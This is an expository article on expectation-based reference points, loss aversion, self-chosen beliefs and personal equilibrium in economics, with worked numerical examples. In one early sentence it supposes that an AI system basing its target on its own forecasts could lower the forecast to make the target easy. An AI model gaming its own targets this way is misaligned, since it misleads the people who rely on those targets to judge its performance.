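# Expectation-based reference points and the incentive to manage one's own expectations

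## Reference points, loss aversion and expectations

An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 will probably see the $50,000 as a loss, even if she has never earned that much before, while a colleague who expected $40,000 will see the same salary as a gain. Economists call the level that separates gains from losses a reference point. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who give the example of the disappointed employee in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), proposed that a person's reference point is what she recently expected to get.

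If expectations set the reference point, the same salary feels better to someone who expected less, so a person could apparently make herself better off by lowering her expectations. It is not obvious that she has a real reason to do this, or that she could if she tried. The same doubt arises for an AI system that bases its target on its own forecasts, since a low forecast would give it an easy target.

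### Loss aversion

Reference points entered economics mainly through prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In prospect theory, people care about changes from a reference point rather than about their final wealth, as the older theory assumed. They dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size (loss aversion). They also show diminishing sensitivity, so going from no loss to a $100 loss hurts more than going from a $1,000 loss to a $1,100 loss. And they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) extended reference points and loss aversion to choices without risk, where a change of reference point can also reverse a person's preference between two options.

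Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Two smaller reviews, summarized in the Healthcare Economist blog post *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), produced lower estimates of 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, from 33 studies of brand choice. Two to one is a reasonable working figure, but these lower estimates are a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

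### From the status quo to expectations

Prospect theory does not specify what the reference point is. Most researchers took it to be the status quo, meaning whatever the person has now. Kőszegi and Rabin pointed out that the experiments behind this view cannot distinguish the status quo from expectations, because the participants in nearly all of them plausibly expected to keep what they had.

Outside the laboratory, a person's expectations can differ from the status quo as a reference point. A worker whose pay falls still adds to her wealth every month, but more slowly than she expected, and she resents the cut as a loss. Someone who dreads a painful dental procedure and learns she does not need it feels relief, although nothing she owns has changed. If the status quo were her reference point, she would feel no different from somebody who had never expected to see the dentist.

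Experimenters have often given mugs or pens to a random half of their participants and found that the owners then value the objects more highly than the others do. The usual explanation for this endowment effect is that owners feel a sale as a loss. But a shopkeeper does not feel a loss when she sells her stock, and a customer does not usually feel the money spent on a planned purchase as a loss. The economist John List found a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect among experienced sports card collectors than among beginners. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that experienced collectors expect to part with many of the cards they acquire. That would explain List's result, but it is an assumption that his result does not establish.

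They called it extreme to assume that the reference point depends on expectations alone, and defended the assumption mainly by arguing that it brings scattered findings and intuitions under one rule.

### The utility function

Write c for the outcome and r for the reference point. The person's utility is

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

The first term, m(c), is consumption utility: the value of the outcome in itself, apart from any comparison. The second is gain–loss utility, the extra satisfaction or pain from doing better or worse than the reference point. In most applications the function μ (mu) consists of two straight lines:

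- μ(x) = ηx when x is above zero (a gain)
- μ(x) = ηλx when x is zero or below (a loss)

Here η (eta) is the weight of gain–loss utility and λ (lambda), which is greater than 1, is the degree of loss aversion. This version leaves out diminishing sensitivity, which the general version allows.

Suppose that η = 1 and λ = 3, and that consumption utility simply equals the salary in thousands of dollars. (A straight line is a good approximation for small sums and only a convenience for salaries.) The employee who receives $50,000 then has the following utility:

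| Salary she expected | Consumption utility | Gain–loss utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 50 | −30 | 20 |
| $50,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| $40,000 | 50 | +10 | 60 |

Kőszegi and Rabin prove the general point: with the outcome held fixed, a lower reference point never makes a person worse off.

A λ of 3 is consistent with estimates of about 2, because λ applies only to gain-loss utility, while the estimates compare overall reactions to gains and losses. An extra unit of consumption utility adds 1 + η to total utility above the reference point and 1 + ηλ below it. With η = 1 and λ = 3, these are 2 and 4, so an observer who compared a person's overall reactions would find losses weighted twice as heavily as gains.

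Consumption utility enters the gain–loss term because the effect of a gain or loss should depend on what the gained or lost thing is worth. Most people would more readily gamble on winning or losing a paper clip than a $10 bill, presumably because losing something nearly worthless hardly hurts. Consumption utility also appears as a separate term, m(c), which matters when the stakes are large. A person whose reference level of water is a quart below what she needs to survive will care far more about gaining a quart than about losing one, however loss averse she is. Prospect theory has no such term, since its value function is defined only over gains and losses.

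When an outcome has several parts, such as a mug and some money, the person feels a gain or loss on each part separately. Take a mug with a consumption utility of $10, and keep η = 1 and λ = 3. Someone who expects neither to get the mug nor to spend anything will pay at most $5, because getting the mug adds 10 plus a gain of 10 to her utility, and paying a price p subtracts p plus a loss of 3p. Someone who expects to keep the mug will ask at least $20, because giving it up subtracts 10 plus a loss of 30, and each dollar she receives adds only 2. Sarver's (2024) lecture slides, *Expectations-Based Reference Points*, derive both limits for general η and λ. For a good worth 1, the buyer's highest price is (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ) and the owner's lowest price is (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η).

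Now suppose the owner is a shopkeeper who expects to sell the mug for $12. If she sells, she has 12 and feels neither gain nor loss. If she keeps it, she has a mug worth 10 and an unexpected gain of 10, but she misses out on the $12 she expected, a loss of 36. Keeping it therefore gives her a total of −16, so she sells at a price that the first owner would have refused. Both women own the same mug at the start, so a theory that takes the status quo as the reference point would predict the same choice for both.

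### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain expectations

Often a person does not expect one definite outcome. She may think $0 and $100 equally likely. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore let the reference point be a whole probability distribution, G. If the outcome is also uncertain, with distribution F, her utility is

U(F|G) = ∫∫ u(c|r) dG(r) dF(c).

Her expected utility is the average of u over all pairs of a possible outcome and an outcome she thought might occur, with each pair weighted by its probability.

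Suppose she expected $0 or $100 with equal probability and receives $50. Compared with $0, the $50 is a gain, and u is 50 + 50 = 100. Compared with $100, it is a loss, and u is 50 − 150 = −100. Her average utility is 0, or 50 − 25η(λ − 1) in general. If she had expected $50 for certain, her utility would have been 50.

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), describe this as a case of mixed feelings and cite an experiment in which people who won $5 from a lottery that could have paid $9 reported both good and bad emotions. The experiment does not show whether the bad feeling outweighs the good one, as loss aversion implies it does, and in 2006 they knew of no evidence on that point. They later argued for it indirectly, reasoning that if relief at escaping the $0 were the stronger feeling, people would seek out risks to enjoy the relief.

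An uncertain reference point also changes a person's attitude to risk. Suppose she can choose between $50 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of $0 and $100. If she had been expecting the $50, taking it is worth 50 to her. The gamble is worth 0 on average, because half the time she gets nothing and feels a loss of 50 (−150 in total), and half the time she gets $100 and feels a gain of 50 (+150 in total). She therefore takes the $50. If she had been expecting the gamble, it is still worth 0, but the value of the $50 also falls to 0, as above, so she is indifferent. Kőszegi and Rabin call this an endowment effect for risk. They had only a little evidence for it, mostly from studies in which people were less averse to risk when selling a lottery ticket than when buying one.

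### Beliefs with a lag

For Kőszegi and Rabin, the reference point is the set of beliefs a person held from when she first thought about the outcome until shortly before it occurred. Suppose she has long expected $100 and learns, five minutes before the payment is due, that she will get nothing. Her belief changes at once, but her reference point does not. Five minutes later she still feels the missing $100 as a loss, worth −300 on the numbers used here, whereas someone who had never expected the money would feel nothing. A person therefore cannot avoid the loss by lowering her expectations at the last moment.

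The theory gives no general rule for how long the reference point lags behind beliefs or when the lag begins. If a shopper has thought for weeks about buying a pair of shoes, her reference point reflects her beliefs about the whole range of prices she might face. If she first considers buying when she sees the shoes, the relevant belief is about the one price in front of her. When a long time passes between a decision and its result, as with an extended warranty, the reference point has time to adjust to the decision itself. Anyone who applies the model has to judge which case applies, and the predictions can depend on that judgment.

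The lag also does not determine which expectations she may hold. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that her expectations are rational, meaning that her beliefs match the true probabilities, including those of her own later behaviour. She can then expect to do only what she will actually do, a condition they call personal equilibrium.

### Earlier models of disappointment

Economists had connected expectations with feelings of loss before 2006. David Bell's 1985 article *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* starts from the observation that $10,000 may please a person much more as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest. In *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, Loomes and Sugden (1986) reduce utility when the result is worse than the prior expectation and increase it when the result is better. Gul's *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (1991) derives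 a related model from axioms, with one more parameter than expected utility theory. The model compares outcomes with the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person values as much as the lottery.

These models reduce the lottery to a single number. If that number is the average, then a person who expected $0 or $100 and received $50 got her reference point and should feel nothing. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, she has the mixed feelings described above. Single-number models also do not distinguish between a person who expected a risk and a person who expected its sure equivalent, so they cannot produce the endowment effect for risk.

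They also differ in timing. In the disappointment models, the reference point forms after the choice and depends on the lottery chosen. Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the difference with a person who has a 50 percent chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If the risk comes as a surprise and she had expected to pay nothing, insurance gives her a utility of −55 − 165 = −220 and the gamble an average of −200, so she declines to insure. If she had expected to pay the premium, insurance gives her −55, with no feeling of loss, and the gamble gives her an average of −90, so she insures. Prospect theory with the status quo as reference point matches the first result, and the disappointment models match the second. Kőszegi and Rabin's model covers both, but for simplicity it leaves out prospect theory's distorted weighting of probabilities. They accepted that some predictions,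 for instance about insurance against unlikely losses, would therefore be wrong.

Theories that determine the reference point themselves need not derive it from expectations. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) calls Kőszegi and Rabin's framework the most prominent of these theories, and proposes a rival in which a person's maximization of her own preferences determines the reference point, with no condition on her beliefs.

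### Satisficing and aspiration levels

An aspiration is the level of outcome that an agent treats as good enough or aims to reach. Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for searching until some option reaches the aspiration and then stopping, instead of looking for the best option available. A strict satisficer puts no value on anything above her aspiration. If the aspiration serves as a reference point, she still wants more after reaching it, but values further gains less. Suppose a taxi driver aims to earn $200 in a day. With η = 1 and λ = 3, each further dollar is worth 4 to her until she reaches $200 and 2 after that, so she may well go home at a point where she would have kept driving if she were still short of her target. Some studies of New York drivers find that those who earn more early in the day stop sooner. Earlier researchers took the daily target as given. Kőszegi and Rabin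 derive it from what the driver expects to earn, so a driver who usually makes $300 has a target of about $300, and a higher one on days that she can tell will be unusually good.

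## What an agent would choose to expect if it were free to

The less the employee expected, the better off she is when she receives $50,000. If she had expected $30,000 instead of $40,000, her utility would be 70 instead of 60, and if she had expected no salary, it would be 100. If she could believe whatever she liked, she would choose the lowest possible expectation.

Kőszegi and Rabin state the result for uncertain outcomes and uncertain expectations in their first proposition. Take two reference distributions, G and G′, and suppose that for every good and every level, G′ gives at least as high a chance as G of exceeding that level. (Economists then say that G′ first-order stochastically dominates G.) For any distribution of outcomes F,

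U(F|G) ≥ U(F|G′).

The proof consists of the word "Obvious". The reference point enters utility only through m(c) − m(r), and a higher r makes that difference smaller.

Earlier theories of disappointment had the same implication. In *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment*, Gollier and Muermann (2006) point out that under Bell's (1985) theory everyone would prefer the most pessimistic expectation, since it removes any risk of disappointment. They consider the theory incomplete for that reason.

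The result holds only for a fixed outcome, but a lower expectation may change what a person does. A taxi driver who expects to earn $100 reaches her target early in the day and may go home with less money than a driver who expects $200. The result also covers only how a person feels when the outcome arrives, not during the weeks or months spent expecting the worst.

### The pleasure of looking forward

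Many people enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and dread a bad one. Economists call these feelings anticipatory utility. Gollier and Muermann give the example of one of them training for a marathon. If he is optimistic, he enjoys three months of imagined success but risks disappointment on the day, whereas if he is pessimistic, he is miserable for three months but may then be pleasantly surprised.

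Anticipatory utility rises with the level of a person's expectations, so it favours high expectations, while gain–loss utility favours low ones. The following calculation is only an illustration of how the two might balance, but one of the published models is a special case of it.

Suppose that a person will receive an uncertain amount x, which she cannot influence, and that she can choose a single number r to expect. Each unit of r gives her a units of anticipatory utility. Her consumption utility from x does not depend on r, so it can be left out. She chooses r to maximise

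a·r + E[μ(x − r)],

where E stands for the average over the true probabilities of x. If she raises r by a small unit, she gains a in anticipation. When x turns out above r, her gain is smaller than it would have been, which costs her η. When x turns out below r, her loss is larger, which costs her ηλ. At the best r, the benefit equals the average cost:

a = η·P(x above r) + ηλ·P(x below r).

The two probabilities add up to 1 if x has a continuous distribution, so

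P(x below r) = (a − η) / (η(λ − 1)).

Her best expectation is therefore a percentile of the true distribution. Take η = 1 and λ = 3 as before, and suppose that x is a bonus that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100:

| Weight of anticipation (a) | Best percentile | What she expects |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | lowest possible | $0 |
| 1.5 | 25th | $25 |
| 2 | 50th (the median) | $50 |
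| 2.5 | 75th | $75 |
| above 3 | highest possible | $100 |

When a is below η, lowering her expectation always makes her better off, even if she is already certain to exceed it. When a is above ηλ, raising it always makes her better off, even if she is certain to be disappointed. When a is between η and ηλ, neither extreme is best. With a = 2, expecting $50 gives her a total of 75 (100 from anticipation, minus 25 in average gain–loss utility), while expecting $0 or $100 gives her only 50.

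She also would not do better with an uncertain expectation of the kind that Kőszegi and Rabin allow. Her total would then be an average of the totals she would get from expecting each possible number with certainty, and an average cannot exceed the highest of those totals.

Greater loss aversion lowers the best expectation. If λ rises from 3 to 5 while a stays at 2, her best expectation falls from the median to the 25th percentile. The same formula describes a bonus scheme that pays a manager for setting a high target, pays a lower rate for exceeding it and deducts a higher rate for missing it.

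A percentile can be far from the average. With a = 2, a person with a 10 percent chance of winning $100 does best to expect nothing, although her average winnings are $10. If her chance is 90 percent, she does best to expect the full $100. So even someone who picks the median, which means her two motives are evenly balanced, would usually not choose an accurate belief.

### When disappointment is the only cost

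Chen (2013), in *Optimistic versus Pessimistic*, develops a model of this kind, in which a person knows the true probabilities of a lottery but can deceive herself about them. Chen fixes the weight of anticipation at 1 and lets η vary between 0 and 1. The person becomes too optimistic on average if her true chance of an above-average outcome exceeds

P* = (ηλ − 1) / (η(λ − 1)),

and too pessimistic if it is below P*. This is the percentile rule with a = 1, seen from the other end: 1 − P* is the best probability of falling short.

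With λ = 3 and η = 0.5, the cut-off is 50 percent. If η rises to 1, the cut-off reaches 100 percent and she always expects the worst. Only her average expectation affects her utility, so many different sets of beliefs with the same average serve her equally well. She can be optimistic overall and still underestimate her chance of the best result.

Chen cites studies in which people were too pessimistic about difficult tasks and too optimistic about easy ones, which fits the cut-off rule. But when there are only two possible outcomes, the rule predicts much more extreme beliefs than the evidence supports. With a cut-off of 50 percent, a student with a 60 percent chance of passing an exam would be certain that she will pass, and one with a 40 percent chance would be certain that she will fail, though real students are seldom so sure.

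Gollier and Muermann also weigh the pleasure of anticipation against later disappointment, but they use a smoother utility function, which can produce less extreme answers. The person chooses between lotteries before she forms her beliefs, so a false belief cannot worsen her choice. They prove that her best expectation never falls when anticipation gets more weight, and they suggest that a longer wait gives it more weight because she has longer to enjoy the prospect. Under a condition they call disappointment aversion, her best expectation also never rises when her true chances get worse.

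They use the model to explain the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices. Many people prefer a sure prize of 1 to a lottery that pays 5 with a probability of 10 percent, 1 with a probability of 89 percent and nothing otherwise. Yet the same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of 5 to an 11 percent chance of 1. This combination violates expected utility theory, because both options in the first pair include an 89 percent chance of 1, and the second pair only replaces it with an 89 percent chance of nothing.

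In Gollier and Muermann's numerical example, the person sets her expectation at 1 for the sure prize, at about 0.86 for the first lottery, and below 0.03 for the two long shots. A high expectation makes her more cautious in this version of the model, so she takes the sure prize in the first choice and the riskier long shot in the second. The example shows that freely chosen expectations could produce the paradox, but other theories also explain it, including prospect theory, which relies on distorted weighting of probabilities.

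### The cost of acting on a false belief

In these models a person can be badly wrong and lose only peace of mind, but in ordinary life she also acts on what she believes. A student who is sure she will fail has little reason to revise, and someone who is sure she will be rich next year may spend her savings.

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) treat worse decisions as the main drawback of a false belief. The person in their model enjoys anticipation and has no special fear of disappointment. Her beliefs are the ones that give her the highest average happiness over her life, calculated with the true probabilities. But she acts as if her beliefs were true, so she cannot enjoy the thought of being rich tomorrow while saving today as though she will be poor.

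Brunnermeier and Parker show that this loss generally does not keep her beliefs accurate. For example, an investor with accurate beliefs puts the best amount of her money into a risky asset, and a small change from that amount makes almost no difference to her expected utility. Slightly exaggerating the asset's prospects therefore lowers her expected utility very little, but it immediately adds to her pleasure in anticipating the returns.

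As an invented example, suppose that an agent who overstates her chance of success by b percentage points gains b units of anticipatory utility but loses 0.05b² units because she makes a worse decision. With an error of 1 point, she gains 1 unit and loses 0.05. With an error of 10 points, she gains 10 and loses 5, and this net gain of 5 is the largest she can get. At 20 points, the gain and the loss are both 20, so she is no better off than if she had been accurate. She therefore does best by being somewhat too optimistic.

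Brunnermeier and Parker also assume that the agent cannot believe in something impossible, such as winning a lottery for which she has no ticket. In their investment problem, she never becomes certain of success. If she did, she would bet so heavily that she would have nothing to live on if the bet failed.

In their model, when the risky asset has a positive expected excess return, an investor who chooses her own beliefs either buys more of it than she would with accurate beliefs or bets against it. She may also buy an asset that loses money on average if it offers a small chance of a very large gain, as a lottery ticket does. In one example of a market, the true chance of a good return is 75 percent, but no investor believes this. At the equilibrium price, 78 percent of investors believe the chance is 82 percent and hold the asset, while the rest believe it is 38 percent and bet against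 it. Because the second group bets against the asset, its pessimism about the asset makes it optimistic about its own bets.

The argument about small errors should apply to pessimism too. If a person cares about disappointment but not anticipation, and her decisions were the best available to begin with, slightly lowering an accurate expectation relieves her at once and does negligible harm to her decisions at first. The harm from acting on a false belief would then limit her pessimism but not eliminate it. Brunnermeier and Parker do not draw this conclusion because their model does not include disappointment.

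Gollier and Muermann object that people in such models are always optimistic about their investments, although many households own no shares. In their own model, for a common class of utility functions, people take less risk than expected utility theory predicts. Chen finds that pessimistic investors trade cautiously if they are unaware of their own biases, but may take more risk than optimists if they are aware of them, because their low expectations leave them with less to fear from a loss.

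If people limit their false beliefs because those beliefs lead to bad decisions, they should become more accurate when errors do more harm. Brunnermeier and Parker note that weather forecasters and professional odds-makers predict very accurately. Chen cites an experiment by Guy Mayraz that conflicts with this prediction. Participants studied a chart of past prices and predicted a later price. All earned a bonus for accuracy. Some also received a payment that rose with the later price, and others received one that fell with it. Those who gained from a high price predicted higher prices, and a larger accuracy bonus did not reduce the bias. A laboratory bonus may be too small to show how people behave when an error could cost them their savings, but the result suggests that they do not precisely balance the pleasure of a belief against the harm it causes.

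Chen also reports a theoretical objection by Ran Spiegler. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, beliefs depend on the payoffs on offer, so adding a third gamble can change a person's beliefs and therefore how she ranks the original two. Most theories of rational choice rule out such a change in ranking.

### As the outcome comes nearer

A person free to choose her beliefs might try to get both benefits. She could enjoy expecting the best for as long as possible, then switch to expecting the worst in time for her reference point to adjust, though the switch itself may hurt.

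Matthey (2008), in *Yesterday’s expectation of tomorrow determines what you do today*, asked 47 students in Berlin to imagine an employee who hears on a Friday that her wage will rise in two months, and on the Monday that this was a mistake. Forty-four students thought that she would be happier that Monday if she had never heard the false news, two saw no difference, and one thought that she would be happier having heard it. Her wage and prospects that Monday are the same in both cases, and two months would be enough for her reference point to adjust, so the students seem to have thought that losing an expectation is painful in itself. They were judging an imaginary person, so the survey shows only what people believe about such feelings.

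Macera Parra (2010), in *Essays on Reference-Dependent Preferences*, builds both effects into a model in which a person waits several periods for a good or bad outcome. In each period she chooses a belief about her chance of success. She enjoys holding a high belief, but she also reacts to changes from her previous belief, and decreases hurt more than increases please. If she raises her belief today, her later selves raise theirs by the same amount, because otherwise they would feel the drop. The downside of today's optimism therefore comes only when the outcome arrives.

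When the outcome is far off, the disappointment that optimism may bring is small compared with the many periods of pleasant anticipation. As the date approaches, fewer of those periods remain and the disappointment matters more. If the outcome is important enough, or the person is loss averse enough, she therefore becomes less optimistic over time, even though she has learned nothing new.

The percentile formula gives a rough idea of this decline. Suppose that each remaining month adds 0.5 to a. With the uniform bonus used earlier, the person would expect $75 with five months left, $50 with four, $25 with three and nothing with two. These numbers leave out the pain the person feels each time she lowers her expectation, which Macera Parra includes. That pain would give the person a reason to change her beliefs less. Students' forecasts of their exam marks tend to fall shortly before they learn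 the results, though chosen beliefs are only one possible explanation.

### Whether anyone can choose a belief

All these models make the doubtful assumption that a person can believe something because believing it would benefit her. If someone offers her $1,000 to believe that a tossed coin has landed heads, she can say she believes it, but she cannot make herself do so. She would need evidence about the coin, and the $1,000 is not evidence. Even if she could adopt the belief for the money, remembering that she had done so would give her a good reason to distrust it.

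The same difficulty arises for defensive pessimism. A well-prepared student may tell everyone she is going to fail, but if she still expects to pass, her reference point is a pass, and her gloomy talk will not protect her from disappointment.

The calculation that the models attribute to her is also odd, because she has to use the true probabilities to know how much disappointment to fear and believe false ones to enjoy the prospect. Gollier and Muermann accept that this takes some cognitive dissonance, meaning that she holds inconsistent views at the same time. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is subconscious, so she does not know that her beliefs are biased and cannot work out the true probabilities from them. Macera Parra, who calls the assumption of chosen beliefs "still controversial", attributes the choice to fast, automatic thinking, and Chen attributes it to self-deception.

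This reply makes the models more plausible as psychology but changes their meaning. If an automatic process adjusts the agent's beliefs for her comfort, she does not decide to expect less, and it would be misleading to say she has a reason to do so that she could act on. The models would describe a tendency in human beliefs and would not be a source of advice.

But a person can influence her beliefs indirectly. Brunnermeier and Parker mention memory: someone who remembers her successes better than her failures will overestimate her chances. They suggest that people start with a hopeful first impression and examine it only when something depends on it. An author may assume that a paper will be easy to write until somebody asks her to present it next week. They also cite models by other economists in which people ignore information on purpose. Other methods are easy to think of. A patient can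 avoid looking up survival rates, and a student who wants to expect less can compare herself only with the best in her class.

These methods are slower and less reliable than choosing a belief outright. They need evidence open to more than one reading, so they may work for a person's view of her own talent but not for the toss of a coin. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest a version of their model in which people can distort only their beliefs about their own ability. The methods also work best on someone who forgets that she used them. A student who remembers why she chose such strong classmates for comparison should correct for that choice. The mechanisms Brunnermeier and Parker describe, a memory for good outcomes and a hopeful first impression, lead to optimism, so a person who wanted to avoid disappointment would have to work against them.

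Kőszegi and Rabin take no position on how freely people can choose their expectations. They write that their utility function could be combined with any theory of how expectations form. They assume rational expectations separately, calling this a "disciplined and largely realistic first pass".

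## Personal equilibrium: expecting only what one will do

Suppose the employee can choose between two jobs that differ only in salary, one paying $50,000 and the other $60,000. If she could choose her beliefs, she would do better to expect $50,000 and then take the $60,000 job, which would give her a utility of 70. But she will prefer the $60,000 job whatever she expected, and if her expectations are rational, she knows this. She therefore expects $60,000, and her utility is 60.

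Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a personal equilibrium (PE) if the agent wants to carry it out once she expects to. Planning to take the $50,000 job is not a PE, because someone who expects $50,000 gets 50 if she keeps to her plan and 70 if she switches. Planning to take the $60,000 job is a PE, because someone who expects $60,000 gets 60 if she keeps to her plan and only 20 if she switches.

### How to check a plan

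Sarver presents the test as a timeline, which comes down to four steps:

1. Propose a plan that specifies what the agent will choose in each situation she might face, for example whether she will buy at each possible price.
2. Work out the probability distribution of outcomes that the plan would produce. If she expects to follow the plan, this distribution is her reference point.
3. Hold the reference point fixed and, in each situation, compare the planned choice with every alternative.
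4. Keep the plan if no alternative is better in any situation. If she would rather deviate somewhere, she could not rationally have expected to follow the plan, so discard it.

In symbols, let Q be the probability distribution over the situations she might face. In situation l she has a set of options D_l, each of which is a lottery over outcomes (a sure outcome counts as a lottery too), and she plans to choose F_l. Her plan as a whole gives her the distribution of outcomes

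G = ∫ F_l dQ(l).

The plan is a PE if, for every situation l and every alternative F′_l in D_l,

U(F_l|G) ≥ U(F′_l|G).

G is the same on both sides because a deviation changes the agent's outcome but not her reference point. If there is only one situation, the condition becomes U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F).

More than one plan can be a PE. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that a person is free to make any plan she will follow through on, so she should make the best one. They call the PE with the highest ex ante expected utility, U(G|G), the preferred personal equilibrium (PPE). Sarver describes PE as a constraint on the plans an agent can make, and PPE as her best plan within that constraint.

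In 2007 Kőszegi and Rabin renamed PE "unacclimating personal equilibrium" to distinguish it from choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE), which applies when the agent commits to a choice early enough for it to become her reference point.

### Buying shoes at a known price

Kőszegi and Rabin's main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a pair of shoes. The shoes are worth 1 to her, in the same units as money, and she knows the price p in advance. As before, η = 1 and λ = 3.

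If she expects to buy the shoes and does, she gets what she expected, and her utility is 1 − p. If she changes her mind, she feels a loss of 3 from missing out on the shoes and a gain of p from keeping money she expected to spend, so her utility is p − 3. She follows the plan as long as 1 − p is at least p − 3, which is true at any price up to 2.

If she expects not to buy and does not, her utility is 0. If she buys after all, it is 2 − 4p, by the same calculation as for the buyer of the mug. So at any price of 0.5 or more, she keeps to her plan.

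| Price | Expected to buy: buys / does not | Expected not to buy: buys / does not | PE | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 / −2.6 | 0.4 / 0 | Buy | Buy |
| 0.8 | 0.2 / −2.2 | −1.2 / 0 | Both | Buy |
| 1.5 | −0.5 / −1.5 | −4 / 0 | Both | Do not buy |
| 2.5 | −1.5 / −0.5 | −8 / 0 | Do not buy | Do not buy |

At any price between 0.5 and 2, both expectations are self-fulfilling. At a price of 1.5, a shopper who expects to buy will pay more than the shoes are worth to her, because going home without them would feel worse. The limits are half and double the shoes' value, the same as for the mug.

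Comparing the two plans in advance gives the PPE. Buying is worth 1 − p and not buying is worth 0, so she buys if the price is below 1 and does not if it is above 1. At exactly 1, both plans are PPEs.

At prices between 0.5 and 2, there is a third PE, in which she leaves the decision to chance. At a price of 0.8, if she expects to buy with a probability of one third, buying and not buying both give her −0.73, so she is willing to randomize. Either definite plan would leave her much better off. Kőszegi and Rabin call such an equilibrium unstable. If she expected to buy with a slightly higher probability, she would strictly prefer to buy, and with a slightly lower one, she would strictly prefer not to.

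### Choices without uncertainty

The shopper's PPE is the choice she would make if she had no feelings of gain or loss. Kőszegi and Rabin's third proposition generalises this. When an agent knows her options in advance and each is a sure outcome, an option is a PPE if and only if it has the highest consumption utility. The proposition assumes that the gain–loss function is made of two straight lines and that the agent can randomise among her options.

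The proof first shows that the option with the highest consumption utility is a PE. Suppose the consumer expects this option and considers switching to another. The other option may be better in some respects, such as money, and worse in others, such as shoes. Since its total consumption utility is no higher, she would lose at least as much consumption utility as she would gain. Losses also weigh more than gains, so she does not switch.

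No other plan is better in advance. A sure outcome that she fully expects brings neither gain nor loss, so its utility is just m(c), and the option with the highest m(c) has higher utility than every other sure outcome. Randomising between two outcomes cannot help either, because she is as likely to get the worse one when she might have had the better as the reverse, and the loss outweighs the gain. For example, at a price of 1, buying and not buying are each worth 0, but tossing a coin between them is worth −1.

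Without uncertainty, then, loss aversion affects neither the behaviour nor the welfare of an agent who follows her PPE. The employee expects $60,000, receives it and has a utility of 60, the same as if she had no reference point.

The proposition does not hold for PE in general, as the example of the shopper who pays 1.5 shows. It also does not hold when the agent is uncertain about her options or their results, because she may then feel a loss even if she carries out her plan.

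### Which expectations remain possible

The equilibrium condition excludes false expectations. An agent cannot expect to do something she will not want to do when the time comes. She also cannot expect less than she is going to get, so she cannot expect nothing in order to enjoy whatever she receives.

But Kőszegi and Rabin rule out this strategy by assuming rational expectations, not by showing that the agent would have no use for a false belief. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, notes that someone whose utility depends on her beliefs may prefer not to be rational, which is never true of someone who cares only about physical outcomes.

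The agent can still choose among self-fulfilling expectations, and the choice can affect how well off she ends up. At a price of 1.5, a shopper who expects to buy the shoes ends up with −0.5, and one who expects not to buy them ends up with 0. She therefore has a good reason to expect not to buy, and if she expects this, she won't buy. At a price of 0.8, she has an equally good reason to expect to buy. So managing one's expectations honestly can mean raising them as well as lowering them, and it always involves changing what one will do.

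The choice exists only if there is more than one PE. The employee has no such choice, because her two jobs differ only in pay and more money is better whatever she expected. The shopper does, because she has to trade one good for another and is reluctant to give up whichever one she expects to have.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The usual way to analyse a series of decisions is to work out what the agent will do in the last one and then work backwards. Kőszegi points out that this method fails when utility depends on expectations. The agent's final decision depends on what she expected earlier, but what she could rationally expect depends on that decision, so expectations and behaviour have to be determined together.

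Game theorists had met a similar problem. In an ordinary game, a player's payoff depends only on what everyone does. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) deals with games in which payoffs also depend on beliefs. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) gives emotions, reciprocity towards other people's intentions and concern for other people's opinions as motives that need such a theory. For example, a diner who would feel guilty about tipping less than the waiter expects can feel fine or ashamed about the same tip, depending on what she thinks he expects.

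Kőszegi and Rabin regard PE as closely related to the equilibrium in these games, but they could not see how to fit their model into the 1989 framework. In that framework, a player's utility can depend on her beliefs about what other players will do, whereas the shopper's utility depends on her beliefs about what she will do herself.

*Loss Aversion Equilibrium* (Shalev, 1997) comes closer. Its players are loss averse, and each has a single number as her reference point. This number must be consistent, meaning that it equals the value she gets when she evaluates her prospects against it. For example, if a lottery pays 0 or 4 with equal chances and shortfalls from the reference point count double, the consistent reference point is 4/3. Against it, 4 counts as 4 and 0 counts as −4/3, which average to 4/3.

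A "myopic" loss-aversion equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player wants to deviate if her reference point stays fixed. In a "non-myopic" one, a player considering a deviation accounts for how it would change her reference point. Shalev proves that every game has a myopic equilibrium. He also proves that in games of perfect information, where chance plays no part and players see all earlier moves, every ordinary equilibrium without randomisation remains an equilibrium when players are loss averse. Kőszegi and Rabin's third proposition is related to this second result. They add that Shalev's equilibrium, applied to a single decision-maker with their utility function, would be personal equilibrium.

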